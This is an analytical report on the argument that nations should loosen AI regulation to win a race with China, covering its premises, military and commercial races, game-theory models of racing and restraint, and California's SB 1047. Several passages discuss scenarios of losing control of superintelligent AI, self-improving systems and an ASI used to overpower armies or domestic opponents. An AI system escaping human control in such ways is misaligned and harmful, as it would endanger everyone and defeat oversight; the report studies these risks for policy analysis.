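# The AI race argument for loosening national regulation

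## What the race argument claims and which rules it targets

The AI race argument is that a country should loosen, postpone or avoid rules on artificial intelligence (AI) because a rival country would otherwise overtake it. American politicians and companies make it most often, with China as the rival, but officials in Brussels and Beijing make versions of it too. In May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025).

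A good deal has to be true before that sentence becomes a reason to drop any particular rule. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. *Lead premise*: the extra speed gained by deregulating becomes an advantage that lasts long enough to matter.
2. *Drag premise*: the rule in question slows AI development enough to affect the race.
3. *Security premise*: being ahead protects the country more than the dropped safeguard would have.
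4. *No-deal premise*: the rival will neither hold back in response nor accept a joint rule.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri formulated the lead, drag and security premises, calling them the "durable lead", "low drag" and "net security benefit" assumptions. The "low drag" label is confusing because the assumption is that drag is high, with licences, disclosure rules and compulsory red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) taking so much time that removing them would speed up development significantly.

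Abiri's list does not include the no-deal premise, but the strategic reasoning depends on it. Even if speed is valuable, leads last and rules slow companies down, a government could keep its rules without losing ground if the rival adopted matching ones. The case for loosening them therefore includes a forecast that the rival won't. Supporters tend to leave this forecast unstated, but David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, came close to stating it in a January 2025 post that Abiri cites. Sacks complained that the Biden administration's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

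### Abiri's case against the argument

Abiri calls the doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each month of extra speed does more for national security than near-term oversight would do by reducing risk, so a state should win the race first and deal with the risks later. Abiri thinks the doctrine's three assumptions, about the lead, regulatory drag and security, are all false. On the lead, he cites Stanford's AI Index, where the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one, in a ranking based on users' votes, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He argues that well-designed rules often speed companies up, and that deregulation removes the tools a country would need against disinformation, biological weapons and the loss of control over future systems. If every power follows the doctrine, each removes its safeguards because the others might, which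 is why the paper's title plays on mutually assured destruction.

The evidence that regulation slows AI development is the thinnest part of the race argument. Most of it comes from outside AI, from drug approval, electric cars, and a British scheme in which financial start-ups try out products under a regulator's supervision. Start-ups in that scheme went on to raise more money, but they had to apply and meet entry conditions, so some of the difference may reflect which firms got in. The evidence closest to AI is mixed. To show that China regulates too, Abiri notes that its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months, which is a long delay in this field. But he also writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the filing process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. He concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis,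 raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. He concludes that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. On that view, the claim that regulation slows AI development has to be argued rule by rule.

Abiri, a critic of the argument, reconstructed these premises in order to test them, and the politicians and companies he quotes do not present their case in that form. He also bases the argument almost entirely on national security, though some supporters would not. Much of Cruz's opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), is about growth. Cruz credits the American technology boom to the light rules of the 1990s, including a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. He says the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. On this view, short leads in AI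 do not undermine the case for lighter rules, which would benefit even a country that was level with China.

The comparison with Europe is poor evidence about AI rules, though. Cruz himself attributes the gap to technology and shale, and digital regulation is unrelated to shale. The law professor Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

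Abiri treats his premises as conditions that must all hold, but in practice they come in degrees and trade off against one another. Even a two-week delay might justify dropping a rule if two weeks' lead were decisive, and a rule that causes a year's delay might still be worth keeping if rivals copy everything within months. He partly concedes this, allowing that sacrificing regulation could be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. How plausible that is depends on which race is meant.

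### Four races under one name

According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, none of the governments and companies competing over AI has a clear idea of what winning would mean. One reason is that the word "race" covers at least four contests.

One race is for military advantage. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, recently ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the principle that "speed wins". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a race needs a finish line and this one has none. Weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them. The only lasting victory, they argue, would be to conquer the rival or permanently cripple its research, which nobody in Washington openly proposes. They name two exceptions where leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced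 chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that does not spread, whereas ideas about how to train a model spread easily through papers, hired researchers and the models' own outputs. The premise that a lead can last looks stronger to the extent that AI depends on chips and power stations.

The commercial race is for customers. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead lasts here either, because users readily switch between models and few network effects tie them to one supplier. Chinese companies compete hard on adoption. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Some rules may even help in this race. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues this from the American right, because Beijing can order its citizens to use AI, whereas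 Washington has to give people a reason to trust it.

The race is also to set standards, both technical and moral. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz warns that AI will reflect the values of whichever nation wins. Maria Cantwell, his Democratic counterpart on the committee, told the 2025 hearing that she too was "all for winning", but she drew nearly the opposite lesson and wanted Congress to pass bills on AI standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Minutes earlier, Cruz had dismissed official guidance documents as "something out of Orwell". Rules are a large part of what Europe brings to this contest, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advises the EU to pair strict standards with industrial policy so that it can credibly uphold its model.

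The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the highest stakes. AGI is a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes why some people expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the world. AI that helps to design better AI might turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

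The lead premise is strongest if AI systems can improve themselves, since a short lead could then be enough. Arbel and Tokson respond that the improvement would have to compound without running into limits on hardware and electricity, and that the rival would soon catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. This scenario also raises the most serious problem for the security premise, because Rendall and colleagues fear that the winner would lose control of what it had built. They also doubt that China is yet committed to this race.

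Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from conflating these contests. For example, a speaker can cite the urgency of the AGI race to oppose a rule on software that ranks job applicants, although that rule affects only the race for customers.

### Whether "arms race" is the right label

In international relations, "arms race" has a fairly specific meaning. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked defence policies, raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Defence budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10% and can grow by 20 or 25%. Countries spend the extra money to keep up and often end up no further ahead. The Anglo-German naval build-up before the First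 World War is a classic case.

AI falls far short of that. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in the fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, so doubling it would have raised the whole budget by less than one per cent. This estimate is old, and such estimates are crude because nobody can count algorithms the way they count battleships. But in a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at roughly 1% of the budget, and described a contest over which military can best absorb the technology. Private investment is far larger, but most of it does not go into weapons.

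Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma." Robert Jervis, who gave the idea its best-known statement in 1978, observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Scholars have long disagreed about what happens next. In the deterrence model, arming quickly discourages attack and so keeps the peace, while in the spiral model, arming breeds mistrust and hostility and makes war more likely. Tests of the two models on large data sets have had mixed results, partly because scholars cannot agree on how to measure an arms race. Charles Glaser argues that arming is sometimes rational even though the rival will match it, and that restraint or arms control sometimes serves a state better. The race argument applies deterrence thinking to regulation, while Abiri's "mutually assured deregulation" describes a spiral.

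In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) object to the arms-race label on other grounds. They summarise an analysis of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. In an arms race, they would expect states to act as single units, seek security above all, treat the contest as zero-sum and regard AI as a weapon. The strategy papers instead describe networks of firms, universities and ministries, combine security with growth and prestige, alternate between zero-sum language and talk of shared gains, and usually present AI as a key technology for the whole economy. Schmid and her colleagues propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" and want politicians to drop the arms-race metaphor, which they think risks escalation. However, strategy papers show how governments wish to be seen, and the ones quoted date from 2017 to 2021, before the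 current boom. Schmid and her colleagues also note that state and industry in the United States have drawn closer since 2025.

Even if these critics are right about the label, the policy question remains unresolved. Abiri sets the metaphor aside and asks whether deregulation would deliver what its supporters promise. Scharre thinks that merely believing in a race can do damage, because it tempts militaries to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is evidence about haste in general. Arbel and Tokson add that talking about a race may create the dilemma it describes, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. They propose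 this mechanism but do not measure it.

### Who makes the rules

The United States has no general federal law on AI. Presidents can direct federal agencies through executive orders, but a successor can cancel them, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. Much of the binding law on AI therefore comes from the states, especially California. Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption.

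The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the elected Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend and adopt. The AI Act of 2024 was passed this way. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member countries, and it takes effect in stages. The same institutions have to pass an amendment to postpone the dates written into it.

In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, and regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, turn it into binding measures, sometimes within months. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes this system as strong state control over private firms that are in effect subordinate to the state's aims. The race argument can justify more government as well as less. The same report finds that American federal policy has moved closer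 to the Chinese model since 2025, with Washington asserting influence over every layer of the AI industry, primarily in the name of winning the race with China.

### Which rules are at stake

The argument bears most directly on rules for training and releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Such rules can require safety tests, published safety plans, incident reports or, at the strictest, a licence. They apply to the few companies at the frontier, and a strict rule could delay a release. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation" and Google asked Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models. Both companies would bear the costs of compliance, so they have an interest in the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*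 recounts how Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad after Trump's inauguration to tell the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Companies with an interest in the argument can still be right, and a licence that held up a training run would slow them significantly, though a duty to publish a safety plan would slow them much less.

Rules on particular uses of AI affect the race differently. The AI Act classes many systems for hiring and credit scoring as "high-risk" and puts duties on the companies that sell them and on the employers and banks that use them. Requiring a bank to check its loan software for bias does not slow the training of the next frontier model. It may lead the bank to adopt AI later or less widely, which matters in the commercial race, and Cruz counts adoption as half of what American dominance requires. At the 2025 hearing he objected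 to testing for "discrimination" alongside audits and risk assessments, as if they all slowed the race in the same way.

Prominent supporters of the race argument make exceptions for consumer and child protection. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz warned that broad AI regulation would put the United States behind China, but he also praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a tailored answer to a real problem. That bill targets intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. It would be hard to argue that banning fake pornography would make a country lose its lead in AI. But a law that preempts all state AI rules would also remove the ones that protect children, unless Congress exempts or replaces them.

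Export controls aim to slow the rival down, so the race can also be a reason to keep them. Americans who agree about the race disagree about these controls. Cruz opposed a Biden rule that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights, arguing that it would have handed markets to China. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that Sacks cited the need to win the race when he defended chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In a discussion published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Representative Brian Mast cited the same need as a reason to keep chips from Chinese companies, because he thinks any computing power sold for civil use in China also serves its military.

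Some supporters want policy changes well beyond AI law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has an agenda for beating China that includes a halt to almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals but also covers copyright, data privacy, energy markets and the recruitment of foreign engineers.

### Civilian rules and military AI

Supporters sometimes invoke the military race against civilian rules that do not apply to the military, such as the EU's AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops or operates them. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. A European arms manufacturer building a military targeting system has no duties under the Act for that system, so delaying the Act's rules on hiring software, or any of its other rules,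 does not reduce its obligations. The United States has no comparable statute, but the Pentagon sets its own policy on autonomous weapons, which state laws on hiring or chatbots do not govern.

The word "exclusively" means that civilian rules still apply to a system a company sells to both hospitals and an army, and Chatham House (2026) describes a blurring of the boundary between civil and military technology. A rule that slowed a general-purpose model could therefore slow the armed forces that planned to buy it. Civilian rules could also affect military strength through the economy. Scharre thinks the more consequential advantages from AI may come in the long run from civilian uses, because productivity compounds and rich countries can afford strong militaries. A supporter who defends civilian deregulation on military grounds has to show that the particular rule slows either the models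 armies buy or the economic growth that funds militaries.

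## The strategic case for restraint, and what models of a race show

Suppose two countries are racing to build the same dangerous technology, and only one makes a rule that slows its developers. The other country, which has weaker safeguards, is now more likely to finish first, and everyone would then have to live with the system it built. This is the best argument for regulatory restraint, meaning that a government holds back from making rules. Even someone who is very worried about AI could accept it and conclude that a unilateral rule, which binds only the developers under one government, makes things worse.

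*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) opposes racing, but one of its examples shows why a government might race anyway. In the example, the United States is about to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of the system. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds off, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, even though doing so risks everyone's survival. With the risk of losing control still at 10%, it would hold off only if it thought the chance of China building ASI was below 10%.

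Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the other half of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals can give up part of its lead to slow down and work on safety when its systems become dangerous, whereas a country with a rival just behind it can't. On this view, dropping a rule today allows more time for caution later, when caution matters more.

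Aschenbrenner did not expect a treaty to provide that time. He wrote that "breakout" is too easy, because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with him, quotes that passage along with Hunter Ash's comparison to nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so each side can threaten to retaliate. Ash thinks building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

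Faster AI development might also help safety directly, an argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out on their opponents' behalf in *Against racing to AGI*. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study, and they can also use those models to do some of the research. If safety research can't get ahead of the most capable models, a rule that slows their development slows safety research too.

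### Whether a lead can be spent

Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On those assumptions, they reply, a rival that sees the United States pulling ahead faces a threat to its survival, so it has good reason to steal the technology or attack the data centres and chip plants behind it.

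They see three ways for the leader to escape this. The rival might not have noticed what ASI means, but then there is no race. The leader might keep its progress secret, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it can still win, but that requires a close race in which both sides put nearly everything into building the system, leaving no buffer for safety.

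The argument about war is probably too simple. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect leaders to keep dismissing superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself quickly. The argument about theft is more plausible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which the highest level would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 they put the leading AI companies at level two or three. If a rival can copy the leader's model, the leader can't pause without the rival catching up.

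A leading country also needs some way to make its developers slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their capabilities stay below the level they know how to handle. Tests can warn them that they are about to cross that line, but a warning only helps if somebody can stop the project. They call this ability "capability restraint", and they think racing weakens it. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a country that intends to use its lead to slow down needs the power to halt its own companies at short notice, and some of the rules that supporters of the race argument oppose would provide that power. A supporter could answer that the government would take over the projects in an emergency. That may be true, but the government would then have to improvise during the emergency.

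Advocates of restraint point out that speed can hurt safety research as well as help it. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives. Technical research also addresses only some of the dangers. A perfectly obedient AI could still serve a dictator or provoke a preventive war, and a race doesn't leave enough time to establish laws and agreements against such things.

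Katzke and Futerman add that victory could harm the winner, which counts against the security premise. A company, project leader or part of the security establishment that controlled a system able to overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower domestic opponents. They think an American ASI built quickly and in secret would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to defend.

All of this concerns an all-out race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish that race from keeping a general technological advantage over China, which they think a country can do without racing to superintelligence. Their reply is therefore a strong argument against a new Manhattan Project, but a much weaker one against merely postponing a disclosure rule.

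### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, while many of their critics describe it as a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The table gives country A's payoffs in each game. Country B's payoffs mirror them, and only the ranking of the payoffs within a column matters.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised game |
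|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

In the stag hunt, if B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. The name comes from two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. Holding back together is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone. So is racing together, because if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

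In a prisoner's dilemma, each side will break a promise to hold back unless penalties make keeping it the better choice. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the promise if it can check that the other is keeping it too. In both games, the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival races. Showing that the race is a stag hunt therefore refutes the claim that countries must race whatever their rivals do, but not the claim that they should race if their rivals will.

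Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They start from the prisoner's dilemma in the table and change two payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but in their revised game racing still does better than holding back if the rival races, and equally well if the rival holds back. Holding back is the better response to a rival's restraint only if cooperation brings some extra benefit, and they argue that it does, for example through shared work on safety techniques.

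Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider forcing the rival to hold back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that countries threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry about escalation if defences against hacking improve and missiles become the only credible threat. Better algorithms would also reduce the need for giant data centres, leaving less to threaten.

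*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple threshold for how dangerous AI must be before the race becomes a stag hunt, in which a country does better to hold back if its rival does. W is the value of winning with a controllable AI, D is the harm of losing control, q is the probability of losing control, and the payoff is zero if nobody builds. A country whose rival holds back gains from racing only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so the game is a stag hunt once q is above W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's claim that the risk would need to be well above 50% amounts to assuming that losing control is no worse than winning is good.

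The formula leaves out the harm of losing to the rival, because a country loses only if the rival races. It does include W, and people will disagree about how large W is. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value victory enormously.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the race can be either game, despite the title. In their model, two equal countries each choose a baseline speed or an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

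If a country's rival has chosen the baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Coming first rather than second is worth A − B, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. With made-up values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.3 for x, the dividing line is c = 1.6. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate the real values, so they don't establish which game the United States and China are playing. They do say that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate, based on a shared view of the risks.

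The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country adds no danger by joining in, so it is bound to join. If a second racer made disaster more likely, as it plausibly would, joining in would be worthwhile only if the gain exceeded the added danger. Abraham and colleagues list this change among the possible extensions of their model.

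They also let the race run over many rounds, each of which has a probability p of ending without AGI. In the meantime a country earns C per round if both are cautious, and F if it alone accelerates. When each country picks one speed and sticks to it, caution on both sides is stable if

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When AGI is far off, p is close to 1 and the left side shrinks towards zero, so the outcome depends on ordinary earnings rather than the final prize, which is decisive when AGI is close. Believing that AGI is imminent therefore makes cooperation harder if the game would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but only if it can detect the other's acceleration.

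### How many precautions competitors drop

In these games a country races or it doesn't. A law usually demands some amount of caution, and for that an older model is more useful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in five steps:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
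3. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. The number e is the teams' enmity. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

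The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. The third step assumes the drag premise, because each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. Many real precautions slow development by less than that.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains ε × se/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

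se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety, as in the paper. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne), or zero once μ is at least ne.

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more competitors. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams take more precautions when there is less enmity between them, and with two teams, halving e to 0.5 eliminates the risk.

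Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. With two teams and both μ and enmity (e) at 1, their formulas give a risk of 50% without information, and 67% if the teams know either their own capabilities or everyone's. With μ at 2, the risk is zero without information, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. It is careful when it can see that the gap is wide, but the gap won't always be wide. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information, but having no information is always at least as safe as either.

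This makes cooperation harder, because countries in a stag hunt need to know whether their rival is holding back, and they cannot easily inspect its precautions without learning how capable its systems are.

### A rule that binds one team

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to test the argument at the start of this section, though they don't examine a rule that binds only one competitor. The figures below are this report's own calculations. There are two teams, A and B, and μ and e are both 1. Neither team knows its own capability or the other's. A law holds A to a safety level of 0.9, and B knows about the law.

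If B chooses safety t, A wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than 0.9 − t. The probability of that is ½(0.1 + t)². Because e is 1, B gets nothing when A wins, so B picks the t that maximises

t × [1 − ½(0.1 + t)²].

The best choice is about 0.75.

| Case | Safety of A and B | A wins | Risk of disaster | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
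| Rule for A, B adjusts | 0.90 and 0.75 | 36% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Rule for A, B stays at 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 18% | 43% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Rule for both | 0.90 and 0.90 | 50% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The race argument is right that the rule makes the less careful side more likely to win. A's chance of winning drops from 50% to 36%. But the risk of disaster also drops, from 50% to 20%, because B has less to fear from a rival held back by the rule and cuts fewer corners. When A does win, its AI is much more likely to be safe, so its expected payoff goes up.

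The second row also shows why a deal might be hard to get. B earns 0.48 if only A obeys the rule and 0.45 if both do. B would sign a joint rule to escape the race in the first row, but once A has bound itself, B would rather stay free. A government that wants its rival to accept a joint rule might do better to bind itself only if its rival does too.

A's gain depends on B's response. If B keeps its safety at 0.50, perhaps because it worries less about disaster or doesn't believe A will obey the law, A's payoff falls to 0.16 and the rule leaves A worse off. The risk of disaster still falls slightly, to 43%. The rule would raise that risk only if B responded by cutting its safety below about 0.43.

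A's gain also disappears if capability matters too little. With e still at 1, A is worse off under the rule when μ is below about 0.34, because precautions then almost entirely determine who wins, and the careful team rarely does. At a μ of 0.3, the rule cuts the risk of disaster from 85% to 27% but also lowers A's payoff from 0.075 to 0.068.

Some supporters of the race argument would say that a rival's win could be worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't cover this case, where enmity is above 1, but the same calculation works there. With μ at 1, A loses from the rule once e is above about 1.26. So a country has a reason to refuse a unilateral rule if it would rather see a disaster for everyone than live under its rival's AI, but not if it fears the two about equally.

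The result changes most when both teams know both capabilities. If A is ahead by 0.3, it wins at a safety level of 0.3 without a rule. Under the rule, B can choose a safety level just below 0.6 and be certain of winning. Over all possible draws, the rule cuts A's chance of winning from 50% to about 0.5% and its expected payoff from 0.17 to less than 0.01. The risk of disaster still drops, from 67% to about 22%. This is the best support the model gives to the race argument as a matter of national interest, and it is relevant because companies publish their models' scores. But the case is extreme. Because the higher score always wins in the model, B can calculate exactly how careful it can be and still win, which no real competitor can do.

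In these variants the rule makes the world safer, but it can help or hurt the country that adopts it. The model therefore gives considerable support to the claim that a unilateral rule can hurt the country that adopts it, but little to the claim that such a rule must reduce safety, unless the side not bound by the rule responds by becoming more reckless.

### When holding back alone pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country is the frontrunner and loss of control can be worse than losing to the rival. Each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The harm from that catastrophe, C, is measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

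Under their formulas, the outcome depends heavily on C. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI (σ = 0.1 in their notation). By this report's calculation, both countries race if C is below about 1.6, and they are in a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each country does better to pause even if the other races. These thresholds are lower if the winner's prize is smaller or if it is more uncertain whether anyone can build ASI at all.

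If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, then for values of C between about 1 and 3.7, it does best to pause while the laggard does best to race. Compared with both racing, this lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 90% to 67%, but it also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%. Supporters of the race argument warn about this situation, with a responsible leader and a reckless pursuer, but in the model the leader should still pause.

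This result calls for caution. A country that "pauses" in the model can still win the race, so pausing looks more like following strict safety rules than like the moratorium on ASI that Roussel and colleagues want to defend. The result is therefore more useful for judging regulation than for judging a moratorium. The 15% is their own estimate, drawn from surveys whose answers vary widely. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and includes Biden's executive order, which has since been cancelled.

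Root (2026) is more pessimistic in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a one-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth but both end up sabotaging each other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated rounds could help, so the effect of repetition evidently depends on what countries can do to each other between rounds. In both papers, cooperation is easier to sustain if the two governments believe the shared danger is large.

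How long the race lasts also matters for regulation. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues model developers who choose between a safe, slow path and a risky, fast one. When a developer can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety win and society suffers the harm. Even then, regulation helps only within the range of risk where developers' interests differ from everyone else's. In a long race, developers are under some conditions too cautious for the common good, and forcing more precautions on them does harm. A government would probably get some of these cases wrong if it applied one strict rule to every kind of AI, or if it dropped all its rules because of a race in one kind.

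## California's safety law for the largest AI developers

California has twice tried to regulate only the most expensive general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, the strict SB 1047, in September 2024, and signed a much lighter one, SB 53, a year later. Both target the companies in the AI race, so they are a more direct test of the drag premise than a rule on hiring software would be.

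### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the calculations done in training) and over $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds that the bill covered modified versions on which a third party had spent $10 million or more, and applied to any company doing business in California.

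Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the list of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

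The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This liability and the duty to be able to switch a model off covered only models under the developer's direct control, so Meta would not have had to recall every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

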